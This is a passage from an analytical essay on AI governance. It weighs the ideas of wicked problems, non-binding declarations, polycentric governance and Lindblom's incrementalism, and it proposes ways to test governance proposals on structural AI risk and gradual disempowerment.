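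Grint later argued, in *Leadership* (2010), that leaders prefer by default to see situations as critical, which leads them to rely on command and often undermines attempts to deal with wicked problems. If so, officials may use the word "wicked" too seldom rather than too often. Grint defines leadership as persuading people to take responsibility for their collective problems. A politician could abuse that idea by making everyone responsible for a problem, so that nobody in particular has to deal with it, but could do this without calling the problem wicked.

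If Grint is right, it is hard to show that the label causes inaction. Suppose cautious ministers like to call problems wicked and forceful ministers like to call them crises. A researcher who compared their records would find less action on the problems called wicked, even if the word had no effect. Officials might also start calling a problem wicked after years of failing to solve it, in which case the failure would have caused the label. Grint's case studies can show leaders describing situations to suit themselves, but they cannot show whether the label causes inaction or only accompanies it.

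There seems to be no experiment on whether calling a problem wicked makes people less willing to act on it or fund a response. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by recruiting, say, 1,200 local officials and giving them one of four versions of the same two-page briefing on office workers who are losing their jobs to AI. One version would not label the problem, one would call it "difficult", one would call it "wicked", and one would call it wicked and add that planners have no right to be wrong. Researchers would assign the versions at random so that cautious officials would not be concentrated in any one group.

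Each official would then divide an imaginary £10 million between programmes that could start at once and a reserve for later, and suggest a target for the minister to announce. They would then all read the same disappointing first-year results and say whether the programme had failed. If the label gives people an excuse for inaction, the officials who read "wicked" should put more money in reserve than those who read "difficult". If it encourages overpromising, they should choose a higher target. If it protects advice from refutation, fewer of them should accept that the programme failed. The fourth group's answers would show whether a reminder about responsibility makes people more willing to act or more afraid to.

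With 300 officials in each group, the researchers would usually detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, for example if 50% of one group and 61% of another said the programme had failed, but they could miss smaller effects. The results also might not apply to officials who manage real budgets and have spent years in a ministry where everyone talks about wicked problems, because the experiment uses imaginary money and a single briefing. Still, a large effect would be a good reason to avoid the word in briefings, and a clear failure to find one would weaken all three charges.

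### Declarations in place of enforcement

Governments can produce a lot of untestable advice without calling a problem "wicked". In November 2023, 28 governments met at Bletchley Park in England and pledged to cooperate on AI safety. Governments made further pledges in Seoul and Paris, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration in New Delhi in 2026. Floridi (2026) argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that the growing number of such documents is making each of them less effective.

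Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, compares this to printing money. If a central bank issues more currency while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, if governments issue more declarations while nobody gains the power to enforce them, each declaration has less influence on what people do. In Aesop's fable, the villagers ignore the boy who cried wolf because his earlier alarms were false. Floridi thinks the danger from AI is real, but that people stop responding to warnings because they have learned that nobody will act on them.

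His explanation is about incentives and would hold equally well if nobody had ever called AI governance wicked. International organisations issue declarations to show they are relevant. Governments and companies sign because signing has almost no downside for them, while refusing would damage their reputations. The declarations are not binding, so signatories have little reason to change what they do. Powerful companies and states that benefit from weak rules may also deliberately encourage more declarations. An outsider cannot easily tell such a deliberate effort from an honest failure to agree, because both lead to the same kind of document.

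Floridi does not object to all non-binding rules. Europe had decades of them on data protection before the General Data Protection Regulation, and they influenced its content. He calls rules of this kind iterative, because they lead towards binding law, and calls the rest substitutive, because they take its place. To tell the two apart while negotiators are still drafting a text, he asks whether it:

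- has an expiry date or a review mechanism;
- prepares for a binding agreement on a stated timetable;
- gives specific responsibilities to identifiable bodies;
- requires monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these features is almost certainly substitutive. Floridi puts the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics in that class. He makes a partial exception for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because governments review one another's progress on them and EU legislators drew on them for the AI Act.

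Two of the four features correspond closely to an actor and a success test. None of the four requires a mechanism, so a declaration could have them all and still not explain how it would reduce any risk. For instance, a treaty might require every government to report each year how many AI ethics committees it had set up, even though nobody had shown that the committees made AI safer.

Floridi also says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. That is more than most writers on the subject offer, but his own evidence is limited. He draws on research by Shlomo Breznitz, which found that people pay less attention to warnings when nothing follows from them. He also draws on a study by Oona Hathaway that linked ratifying human rights treaties to worse human rights practices under some conditions, a finding he calls contested.

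Floridi's best case is the technology industry between 2004 and 2019, when companies produced many codes of conduct and ethics boards. He thinks none of them really changed what senior executives did, and that change came only with binding European law. He is criticising work he took part in, since he advised or belonged to the initiatives he names. But one industry's experience cannot show that the codes delayed the laws. The codes may have made no difference, or even helped by showing legislators that voluntary measures were not enough.

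It may also be too early to judge the AI declarations. By Floridi's own account, non-binding rules on data protection took decades to become law, and governments agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear explosions. The Bletchley declaration is three years old. He replies that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology did, and that the actors best placed to strengthen the rules have the least interest in doing so. These are good reasons not to wait 23 years, but they don't show that the declarations have made a treaty less likely.

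If Floridi is right about the incentives, persuading negotiators to stop using the word "wicked" would change very little, because the parties would still lose little by signing and a lot by refusing. Researchers could test his explanation against the one based on the label by scoring a large set of international agreements on his four features, including agreements on subjects that people rarely call wicked, such as aviation safety. They could then check whether the negotiators' briefing papers described the problem as wicked or intractable. If the label matters, agreements that followed such briefings should have fewer of the features than other agreements whose parties faced similar incentives.

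## When "polycentric governance" names a mechanism and when it only describes many actors

The governments that signed the Bletchley declaration each make their own rules on AI, so AI governance already has many centres. A recommendation for polycentric governance of AI has therefore already been met unless it means more than the involvement of many bodies. The scholars who developed the theory made a further claim, that independent bodies can achieve good results together if they adjust to what the others do, follow some shared rules and have ways to settle their conflicts.

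### What polycentric theorists claim

Elinor Ostrom applied the idea of polycentric governance, which her husband Vincent and his co-authors had used for American cities, to fisheries, forests and the climate. *Governing Climate Change Polycentrically* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) quotes her as counting families, firms, cities and international regimes among the independent authorities in a polycentric system.

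In the case of climate change, she thought the direct benefits to people who cut emissions would drive such a system. People who insulate their homes, for example, spend less on heating whatever other countries do, so they have a reason to act before governments agree on a treaty. She expected the resulting emissions cuts to add up slowly and did not think they could replace diplomacy.

Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby worked out in more detail what a polycentric system needs to work well. Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, presents their model, which they published as an article in 2019. A body counts as a decision-making centre only if it makes rules with some independence. A charity that advises a ministry or pays for research plays a supporting role, so not every stakeholder is a decision-making centre. The centres must also take account of one another, whether they cooperate,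 compete, or come into conflict and resolve it.

A system can meet this definition and still govern badly. Carlisle and Gruby therefore added seven conditions that make success more likely:

1. The centres use different rules and policies.
2. Some general rules apply to everyone in the system.
3. The centres meet, or have other ways to learn from one another.
4. People can hold decision makers to account.
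5. There are several ways to settle conflicts, both formal and informal.
6. Centres exist at different levels and across political boundaries.
7. The centres' authority covers the whole area of the problem.

A system that meets these conditions should adapt better to change, produce rules that suit local circumstances and survive the failure of any one policy. Carlisle and Gruby do not think these benefits are guaranteed, and they say nobody knows how much independence a centre needs.

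The general rules are a weak point in the theory. Jordan and colleagues report that theorists disagree about whether these are informal norms or formal rules enforced by courts and agencies. The system begins to resemble a single hierarchy if a court or agency can overrule every centre, but a powerful centre may ignore rules that are only norms. Anyone who proposes such a system needs to choose between the two kinds of rules.

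Scholars have also claimed nearly opposite effects for polycentric governance. Some say other bodies can step in when one fails, and others that the whole arrangement is vulnerable to funding cuts. Some expect local bodies to be more accountable, while others think nobody will know who is in charge. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the same processes produce both the strengths and the weaknesses. If so, a writer who only calls a system polycentric has not predicted which to expect.

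### How much protection several centres give

Elinor Ostrom used a row of coastal fisheries to explain why several centres of authority might be safer than one. Suppose every new policy has a one in ten chance of failing. If a single agency governs the coast, each of its policies has a one in ten chance of failing everywhere. If three independent authorities each choose their own policy, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand.

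The sum is correct, but it depends on the authorities making their mistakes independently. Suppose each authority's total risk is still 10%, but this includes a 5% chance of a mistake they all share, perhaps because they hired the same adviser. The chance that all three fail is then just over 5%, about fifty times as high as before. The polycentric structures that *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* favours for AI would therefore give little protection if every regulator relied on the same company's safety tests.

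The example also depends on damage staying where it happens. With three authorities, the chance that at least one fails is 27%, and with ten it is 65%. That may be acceptable if overfishing in one bay leaves the other bays healthy. But if one regulator lets a company publish a dangerous AI model that anyone can download, caution by other regulators will not help much. For harms that spread like this, adding independent centres can increase the risk.

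### Evidence from police departments and a reef

In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge the many small police departments around American cities. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea by comparing large and small departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis. Other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. None of these studies found a large centralised department that did better across several indicators.

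A wider study covered 80 metropolitan areas with more than 1,400 police agencies. Two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so services overlapped less than the reformers supposed. The most efficient departments achieved more with the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. But efficiency was also higher in areas where only a few bodies ran the radio systems and crime laboratories.

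This is good evidence against the belief that bigger departments are always better. The results favour many bodies for patrols and few for laboratories, so they do not show that more centres are better in general. The researchers could not assign departments to neighbourhoods at random, so other differences between the neighbourhoods may explain part of the result.

After a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, near St. Louis, in 2014, many commentators called for the area's local governments to merge. Jesse Walker replied that centralisation could make things worse, as summarised in Reason's *Jesse Walker on Elinor Ostrom, Local Government, and How Not to Fix the Ferguson Police* (2014). The older studies cannot settle that dispute, because a department may answer calls quickly and still mistreat some residents.

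The 1970s studies had seemed to support community policing, but later research was discouraging. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) describes community policing as generally ineffective and attributes this to strategic behaviour among federal, state and local law enforcement. Mutual adjustment can make matters worse as well as better. If the paper is right, the centres did adjust to one another, but residents did not benefit.

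Carlisle and Gruby applied their model to a reef fishery in the north of Palau, a small Pacific island nation. They found six overlapping centres, including the national government, two state governments and traditional chiefs. Three of the model's seven conditions were present and the other four were partly present. The centres had closed some areas to fishing, banned catching certain species and kept trying new policies, often at the suggestion of conservation groups.

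But enforcement was weak. Fishers from elsewhere poached, and local fishers often broke the rules on particular species. Carlisle and Gruby concluded that the system had only partly gained the ability to adapt and the protection that comes from having several policies. An analyst who counted only centres and regulations would have judged the system a success.

Overlapping duties can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Carlisle describes a study by Evan Lieberman of infectious disease control in the Eastern Cape of South Africa, where several bodies had the same tasks. Each could leave the work to the others, and citizens did not know whom to blame. By contrast, Benjamin Sovacool has argued that interest groups find it harder to capture several levels of government than one. Both could be right. Bodies that share a duty to provide a service, such as delivering a vaccine, may each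 wait for the others to act, but if they share a power to stop abuses, such as blocking unlawful orders in court, citizens can turn to another when one fails them.

### Evidence from climate policy

Jordan and colleagues turned polycentric theory into five propositions, and the contributors to their book compared these with what states, cities, companies and international bodies had done about climate change. They reviewed existing evidence rather than running an experiment, so they could not compare the outcome with what would have happened under a single climate authority. The table summarises the results as of 2018.

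| Proposition | Evidence in favour | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **Local action:** people organise themselves close to the problem | Cities and companies acted without waiting for a treaty, often for other benefits such as lower costs | Richer countries took part far more, and whole economies had not begun deep cuts in emissions |
| **Mutual adjustment:** independent bodies start to collaborate spontaneously | When the US president said in 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, 900 businesses and 300 mayors pledged to stick to it | States had started about a third of the cross-border initiatives, so not all of the cooperation was spontaneous |
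| **Experimentation:** trying different approaches shows what works | Emissions trading began inside a couple of oil companies and became national and EU policy | There were few evaluations, and most of them predicted results instead of measuring them |
| **Trust:** bodies that organise themselves trust each other more and aim higher | Some initiatives did work together | City networks competed for members, and most had little or no monitoring |
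| **Overarching rules:** local efforts work best under shared goals and ways to settle disputes | The UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement set common goals | A state that misses its own target does not break international law by doing so |

The lack of measurement is the most serious failure, because learning depends on measurement. Elinor Ostrom had expected monitoring to develop by itself at every level, but for the most part it had not, so nobody could say how much the new initiatives had reduced emissions. People also called almost any new policy an "experiment", but far fewer policies included a controlled comparison.

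These findings show that researchers can test parts of the theory, though they do not refute it as a whole. Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema also review work that connects different kinds of rules to different degrees of polycentricity, which helps researchers study polycentricity as a cause of other outcomes.

### Five questions for a polycentric proposal

The theory and the evidence suggest five questions for anyone who recommends polycentric governance:

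- Which bodies are the centres?
- What can each of them decide and enforce?
- What information about the others does each centre receive and respond to?
- Which shared rule applies to all of them, and who settles disputes about it?
- What result would show that the arrangement is failing?

Maine's lobster fishery, another of Carlisle's examples, answers most of them. Groups of fishers known as "harbor gangs" control who may fish and make some of the informal day-to-day rules. State law protects the breeding stock, and officials have stepped in when local failures threatened it. An analyst could add regular counts of breeding lobsters as the shared information and treat a decline over several years as a sign of failure, without needing to know in advance what rules the gangs will invent.

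### The "Digital Gorilla" proposal

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a "federalized, polycentric governance architecture" for AI. They argue that lawmakers treat AI as a product or as infrastructure, although some systems now behave more like institutions. They want to recognise these systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that AI is conscious. A system qualifies if others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass it, as when a bank freezes an account because fraud-detection software has flagged it.

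The three writers map how each actor exercises economic power, control over information and public narratives, recognised authority, and physical force. They then divide their proposals between local and central bodies, taking the US constitution as a model. At the local level, communities could veto the use of an AI system after an assessment of its effects, and the system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. At the centre, independent bodies could subpoena documents, and the law would keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum.

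These are definite powers that a legislature could enact. The proposal is less clear about who the centres are than about what they could do. "People" cannot veto anything until a law assigns the decision to a town council, a referendum or someone else. "The state" includes both the town that refuses a system and the ministry that wants to install it.

Treating AI as an actor adds to the difficulty, because a court can subpoena a company but not its software. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that an AI system cannot explain itself or promise to reform, and they place legal duties on whoever deploys it. Most of their concrete proposals would work just as well without counting AI as a fourth actor. They leave open who should be accountable when a decision made with AI causes harm.

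Their list of "checks" also mixes legal powers with harms. The state can check AI by banning a system, while AI supposedly checks the state by moving faster than regulation and by undermining its legitimacy with misinformation. In a constitution, a check is a recognised power, such as a veto, to stop somebody. If misinformation counts as a check, a society could have many checks and still be in serious trouble.

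To gather information, they recommend continuously monitoring indicators such as market concentration, public trust and the number of new companies. They want some indicators to trigger action on passing "defined levels", but they do not set the levels. Instead they offer a grid with two scales, "aspiration" (roughly, freedom and opportunity) and "stability". They advise policymakers to open up a society that has stability without aspiration, and to add structure to one that has aspiration without stability.

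Without thresholds, two officials could place the same country in opposite corners of the grid and recommend opposite policies. Any bad result would also be a reason to rebalance within the architecture, and none would show that the architecture was a mistake. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They could make this warning testable by setting a maximum time for a decision.

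One of their examples shows how to fill the gaps. They report that a British government system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Suppose Parliament let half of all local councils, chosen at random, refuse such a system. The ministry would publish the number of wrongly flagged claims in each area every three months, and a tribunal would decide whether the ministry could override a refusal. If after two years the councils with a veto had as many wrongly flagged claims per thousand as the others, the veto would have failed at its main purpose. This proposal would answer all five questions for one use of AI.

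### The case for embracing fragmentation

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that 2025 ended the hope of a single global framework. The European Union, China, American states and dozens of countries are writing incompatible rules, which the article treats as a fact to live with rather than a failure. It argues that the governance that matters will develop where organisations use AI, for example in banks' credit decisions, drug companies' laboratories, city governments and hospitals. It also predicts that companies that learn to navigate the different rules will shape AI's future.

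The argument gives researchers specific things to study. They can more easily examine how a bank's software treats loan applicants than the state of "global AI governance". The author is probably also right that a worldwide agreement will take a long time.

However, a polycentric system needs more than many centres with incompatible rules. In this opening argument, companies adjust to regulators, while polycentric theorists also expect regulators to adjust to one another. A bank that faces five sets of rules might apply the strictest everywhere, or it might move as much business as possible to the most lenient country. Similarly, Jordan and colleagues ask whether dispersed authority over climate policy leads to a race to the top or to the bottom. As introduced, the case for embracing fragmentation includes no shared rule that would favour the better outcome, and no result that should change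 a reader's mind.

The article does not present fragmentation as polycentric governance, so it would be unfair to fault it for not describing such a system. But supporters of polycentric governance should not cite fragmentation as proof that their system already exists. They could check by looking at a product that a company sells in many countries, such as software that reads medical scans. If the company keeps the strictest country's safeguards when it sells to the most lenient, fragmentation is doing less harm than critics fear. If it removes them, the regulators need a common minimum.

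Decker, in *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, applies the theory to a specific body, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where representatives of the EU's member states meet. He thinks the board could make regulation more responsive. The national authorities are the centres, and the AI Act is the rule they share. Researchers could test his claim by measuring how long the other authorities take to act after one reports a dangerous system.

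### Whether naming the actors defeats the purpose

Supporters of polycentric governance can object to these questions. They favour many centres because nobody knows the solution in advance, and a proposal that must list every actor and every result becomes the kind of central plan they wanted to avoid. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom treated policies as experiments and thought any single set of rules would probably fail.

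History gives this objection some support. When Pasadena first suffered from smog, the districts that would later regulate it did not yet exist. Few people could have predicted that a trading scheme inside a couple of oil companies would become European climate policy. Carlisle and Gruby say that the general rules must let new bodies join, because the existing ones may be inadequate.

The objection is right that a proposal should not have to list solutions or newcomers. But somebody still has to give the first centres their powers, decide what they must publish and say how others can join. These decisions don't determine what the centres will discover. Maine's lawmakers, for example, could protect breeding lobsters without telling each harbour how to divide its fishing grounds.

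The climate evidence also counts against leaving everything to local discovery. Cities and companies tried many things, but there was so little monitoring that others could not tell which were worth copying. However, a city may refuse to join a network if it has to publish embarrassing figures, and heavy reporting requirements could discourage the volunteers who make the system work. These risks are a reason to limit reporting to two or three figures in a common format, not to drop it entirely.

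Discovery also takes time. Emissions trading was first tried in the 1970s and took decades to spread. A government can risk such a long search only where mistakes are local and reversible; otherwise, it needs a common limit first.

Suppose a government wants to keep officials from deferring to AI systems when deciding housing applications. It could let ten cities each choose a method, but forbid all ten to reject an applicant without a human review. Every year, independent assessors would recheck a random sample of decisions in these cities and, for comparison, in ten similar ones, and publish the error rates. If after three years the error rates had not fallen relative to the comparison cities, and none of the ten had adopted a better method from another, the government would have good evidence that local discovery was not working.

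## When "muddling through" is a method and when it is an excuse

In everyday English, people who muddle through have no plan and hope for the best. Lindblom used the phrase in 1959 for a specific procedure, so officials who are only improvising can claim his support without following it. Governments now decide much of their AI policy case by case, and critics need a way to tell whether those governments learn from one case to the next.

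### Lindblom's procedure

Lindblom thought good administrators already worked roughly like this:

1. They start from the policy in force and pick a few alternatives that differ from it slightly.
2. They compare what each alternative would do, and settle which goals matter most by choosing among them.
3. They leave some consequences out, and count on other groups and agencies to defend the interests they neglect.
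4. They adopt one alternative and watch what happens.
5. They correct the policy and start again.

A minister reviewing unemployment benefit, for instance, might compare paying it for six months with paying it for nine. The minister would not consider abolishing the benefit, and would not have to decide in the abstract how much security is worth in taxes, because choosing nine months answers that question for now.

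*Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), a reprint of part of Lindblom's article, gives two reasons for staying close to present policy. Democracies rarely adopt large policy changes, so proposals for them are politically irrelevant, and officials know most about policies like those they have already tried. Lindblom also thought small steps help officials learn. Each step tests the predictions behind the previous one, and officials can often correct a mistake quickly.

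Lindblom defended the third step, which sounds reckless, by arguing that nobody can consider everything and that in a country like the United States almost every interest has a "watchdog". For example, no part of the American government oversees the distribution of income as a whole, but farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and housing agencies each push for their own concerns, and a problem that one of them ignores becomes central for another. Polycentric theorists also rely on this mutual adjustment. Lindblom admitted that some watchdogs are weak, and that one agency might destroy something valuable before another could act.

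He later became more doubtful. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of the theory fifty years on, he was suggesting by 1979 that elites dominated decisions, and by 1990 he thought business elites gained from impairing how ordinary citizens think. This is a serious problem for muddling through structural AI risk. If people are losing influence over the state, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds, the watchdogs for their interests grow weaker just as they are needed more.

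When Lindblom revisited muddling through in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he included a sequence of trials, errors and revised trials in the method. Errors can improve a policy only if someone who can change it learns of them. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that the full strategy no longer exists as a distinct approach to policy, but that its main parts are flourishing in fields such as computer science. One of these parts is local search. A program that plans delivery routes might swap two stops, measure the new distance and keep the swap if the route is shorter. A government that adjusts unemployment benefit every year but never checks how long people stay out of work leaves out the measurement step.

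Local search can also get stuck on a route that every small swap would lengthen, even though a completely different route would be much shorter.

### Dror's three conditions

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, made a similar complaint about Lindblom's theory in 1964, in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* He feared that it would comfort officials who did not want to change anything, because they could now present their inertia as science. He thought the method worked only under three conditions:

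- **Tolerable results:** present policy works well enough that small improvements will do.
- **Continuity in the problem:** the problem stays much the same, so past experience with it is still useful.
- **Continuity in the means:** the ways of dealing with the problem stay much the same too.

The first condition rules out policies that are failing badly, since a slightly different version will probably fail too. The other two concern knowledge. If a new disease appears, a health ministry cannot learn much by comparing small changes to last year's vaccination schedule. If somebody invents a vaccine for an old disease, the best policy may be nothing like the current one.

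Lindblom replied in the same journal with *Contexts for Change and Strategy* (1964), and he returned to the charge of conservatism in 1979. He argued then that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare major reform. His 1959 article had already given the example of American parties, which came to accept government responsibility for the unemployed bit by bit, from the early 1930s to the Employment Act of 1946. The overall change was large, but people who lost their jobs in 1931 might not have found the results tolerable in the meantime.

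Lindblom was right that small steps can add up, but this does not answer Dror's point about continuity. Taking those steps faster does not help officials whose experience no longer applies, and it can leave them with less feedback. If each policy change takes two years to show its effects and officials make one every six months, they will have made three more before they learn what the first one did.

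It is also unclear how much inertia the theory causes. *Lindblom's lament* draws on later research into political institutions and cognitive psychology to explain why the status quo is so persistent. Officials may keep existing policies for reasons unrelated to Lindblom, and Dror's objection applies only to those who use the theory to justify doing so.

Another weakness of proceeding by small steps is that officials mostly look where they have had trouble before. Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn explain this using Etzioni's comparison with weather cameras, in a chapter reprinted in the Department of Public Health & Policy's course reader *Health Policy* (1992). An incrementalist would point the cameras only at places that had produced storms. Etzioni proposed adding a wide-angle camera that roughly scans the whole sky and shows where to look more closely. Hogwood and Gunn object that he gave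 no criteria for deciding which issues deserve the closer look, and they would match the method to the issue.

A writer who recommends muddling through should show that Dror's three conditions hold, or explain what will make up for a missing one. The writer should also say what officials will observe and who will correct the policy.

### Deal by deal in Washington

*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) gives an example of improvisation that fails this test. In early June 2026 Anthropic released two powerful models, Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version called Fable 5. Days later the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models altogether. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

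The government later lifted the restrictions, but by mid-July it had not officially explained why it had imposed them or what had changed. Anonymous officials and other people speaking for the government suggested that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. But Bailey points out that weaker models, available to the public since October 2025, had the same vulnerability.

Officials skipped most of Lindblom's steps, though taking one case at a time may look like muddling through. Cutting off every foreign user at once was a large change. Nobody said publicly what the order should achieve, so outsiders could not check whether it had worked. Officials may have learned something in private, but the next company to release a powerful model could not tell from the episode what the government would do.

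Lindblom expected people with limited knowledge to move cautiously. *Assessing incrementalism* argues that they might equally take a big gamble if they want to look decisive and few institutions constrain them. Bailey does not establish what the officials wanted, but he thought the United States had no reliable way to measure the risk from the most advanced AI, no agreed process for acting on it, and no institution built to do either.

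His remedy would bring American policy closer to Lindblom's method. He wants the government to score the risks of AI models much as security experts score software flaws, using a draft by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A "response ladder" would attach a fixed action to each level of severity. If the ladder ran from a private warning to a ban, officials would have small steps to choose from. They would also have to treat a known flaw in a new model as they had treated the same flaw in an older model, or explain why not.

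Bailey clearly says what to observe, including the scores, the results of independent audits, and how models behave after release. He is less clear about who would correct course. He would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, and connect it to the security agencies. He also asks for rules on who decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and recourse, but he does not name the decision-maker.

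The scores would cover only part of the problem. A scale based on ratings of software flaws suits dangers that someone can find in a particular model. It would miss a fall in the share of income that companies pay to workers, because no single model would be the cause.

### Deferring rules while building capacity

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to start recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws. Winter and Bullock think AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can predict the risks in detail. Some regulation will then be unavoidable, and because these preparations take years, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

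The speed of AI progress is the main reason to doubt that Dror's second and third conditions hold here. Winter and Bullock's example is a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of one of the world's best models, so the threshold would have been out of date almost at once. AI is also changing how companies build AI. Bailey reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, up from a few per cent a year earlier. Officials therefore cannot assume that they can predict what next year's model will do from last year's, although not everything changes this fast, and a benefits agency can still learn from last year's wrongly refused claims.

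Winter and Bullock would make up for the missing continuity by preparing new means in advance. They want companies to report their safety tests and security measures to a federal agency, independent auditors to check those reports, and legal protection for employees who disclose a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. They would also leave the definition of an advanced model to a regulator, which can update it faster than a legislature. The reporting need not take much work. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.

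These proposals say who would collect information and what they would collect, but they are weak on when waiting should end. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs, but their list of policies does not include a specific event. They write that governments should act if it becomes clear that regulation is needed. A company and its regulator may disagree for years about whether it is clear, while the company can carry on as before. A law could avoid this by specifying the event. For example, it could require official approval for any new model once one has broken into a replica of a power company's network in a government test.

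Their case for spending is also hard to test. They would have governments spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. That argument supports nearly every measure with a 5% chance of helping, so it does not show which to fund first. And if AI progress stalls, they can say the preparation was still a sensible precaution. A government could at least test whether it had built the capacity by timing how long CAISI takes to evaluate an unfamiliar model and counting its vacant specialist posts.

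Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to keep regulators in check. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* warns that the White House may fail to do its part. President Biden's order on AI lasted only until the first week of the next administration. The essay therefore favours checks that Congress has written into law. Under one bill, an AI company employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger could go to federal court if the Department of Labor did not decide the case within 180 days. The essay also proposes giving Congress its own technical advisers again, as it had from 1972 to 1995, and giving state attorneys general expert help.

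These would be watchdogs in Lindblom's sense, and a hostile president could not easily remove them. The essay concedes that spreading authority this way could also slow down a president with good policies. That is a real drawback if a danger is moving quickly, but a single office with the power to respond immediately may also choose not to.

The states are watchdogs too, though these writers disagree about their value. Bailey sees state laws, such as the one in Illinois that requires outside audits of AI models, as a sign of federal failure that leaves companies with fifty sets of rules. Winter and Bullock call that burden almost purely hypothetical. They opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025, and want Congress to wait to see which laws cause trouble and then override only those. This is the part of their essay closest to Lindblom's procedure,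 because they say what would prompt a correction and who would make it. But Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it might take a long time to correct a bad state law.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer gradual measures for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations put it to use, which they expected to take decades. They favoured resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over tight limits on who may build advanced AI. Their measures include incident reports, early warning systems, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government and several regulators instead of one.

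In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Their forecast about pace supports Dror's second condition. If hospitals take ten years to reorganise around AI, a health ministry can study the first few and correct its rules before the rest follow.

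To test whether governments have time to proceed gradually, researchers could pick twenty occupations and measure how long employers take to hand most of the work to AI once it can do it. If the delay is usually several years, governments have time to learn. If it shrinks to a few months in many occupations, the case for proceeding gradually becomes much weaker.

It is harder to say who would correct course, because no one is in charge of "societal resilience", although the separate measures do have people responsible for them. For example, a regulator can receive incident reports and order a hospital to stop using a faulty system. This works best for harm that occurs as a distinct incident, and nobody files a report when a government becomes slightly less dependent on its citizens.

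Slow harm can also appear to meet Dror's first condition at every stage. If American workers' share of national income fell from 60% by half a percentage point a year, each year's result would look tolerable compared with the last, but after twenty years the share would be 50%. Officials who compare each policy only with the previous one might never see a reason to change direction. They could avoid this by choosing a baseline year now and having the national statistics office report the total change since then to the legislature. The legislature would have to decide in advance how large a fall it would accept.

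## What proposals on structural AI risk specify and what they leave out

Several writers have proposed remedies for structural AI risk, but most of the proposals are clearer about what to measure than about who should respond or how the response would help. For example, a legislature that had decided how large a fall in workers' share of income it would accept would still need to know what to do once the fall passed that limit.

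### Four remedies for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues group their remedies for gradual disempowerment under four headings: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and aligning whole systems, such as an economy, with what people want. They think a robust response needs progress on all four.

Their suggestions for measurement are the most concrete. They would measure labour's share of national income, and AI's share separately from both labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular content people still create, and how complex new laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

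Some of these are harder to measure than they sound. If a law firm charges £1,000 for a contract that an AI system drafted and a solicitor checked in twenty minutes, the accounts will show only the solicitor's pay and the firm's profit. Statisticians would need a new rule for deciding how much of that money to attribute to AI. The complexity of laws is easier to score, but tax codes were baffling long before AI, so a high score wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

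Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how well elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence what governments do. Political scientists already have a method for this. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Repeating the study every few years could show whether ordinary people's influence was shrinking further. But the original result means their influence was limited well before modern AI, so finding little influence today would not show that AI was the cause.

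Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a more basic gap. The open research questions they list include where the tipping points lie and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Without those answers, a government that learned AI made 30% of the major decisions at the country's companies would not know whether that was dangerous.

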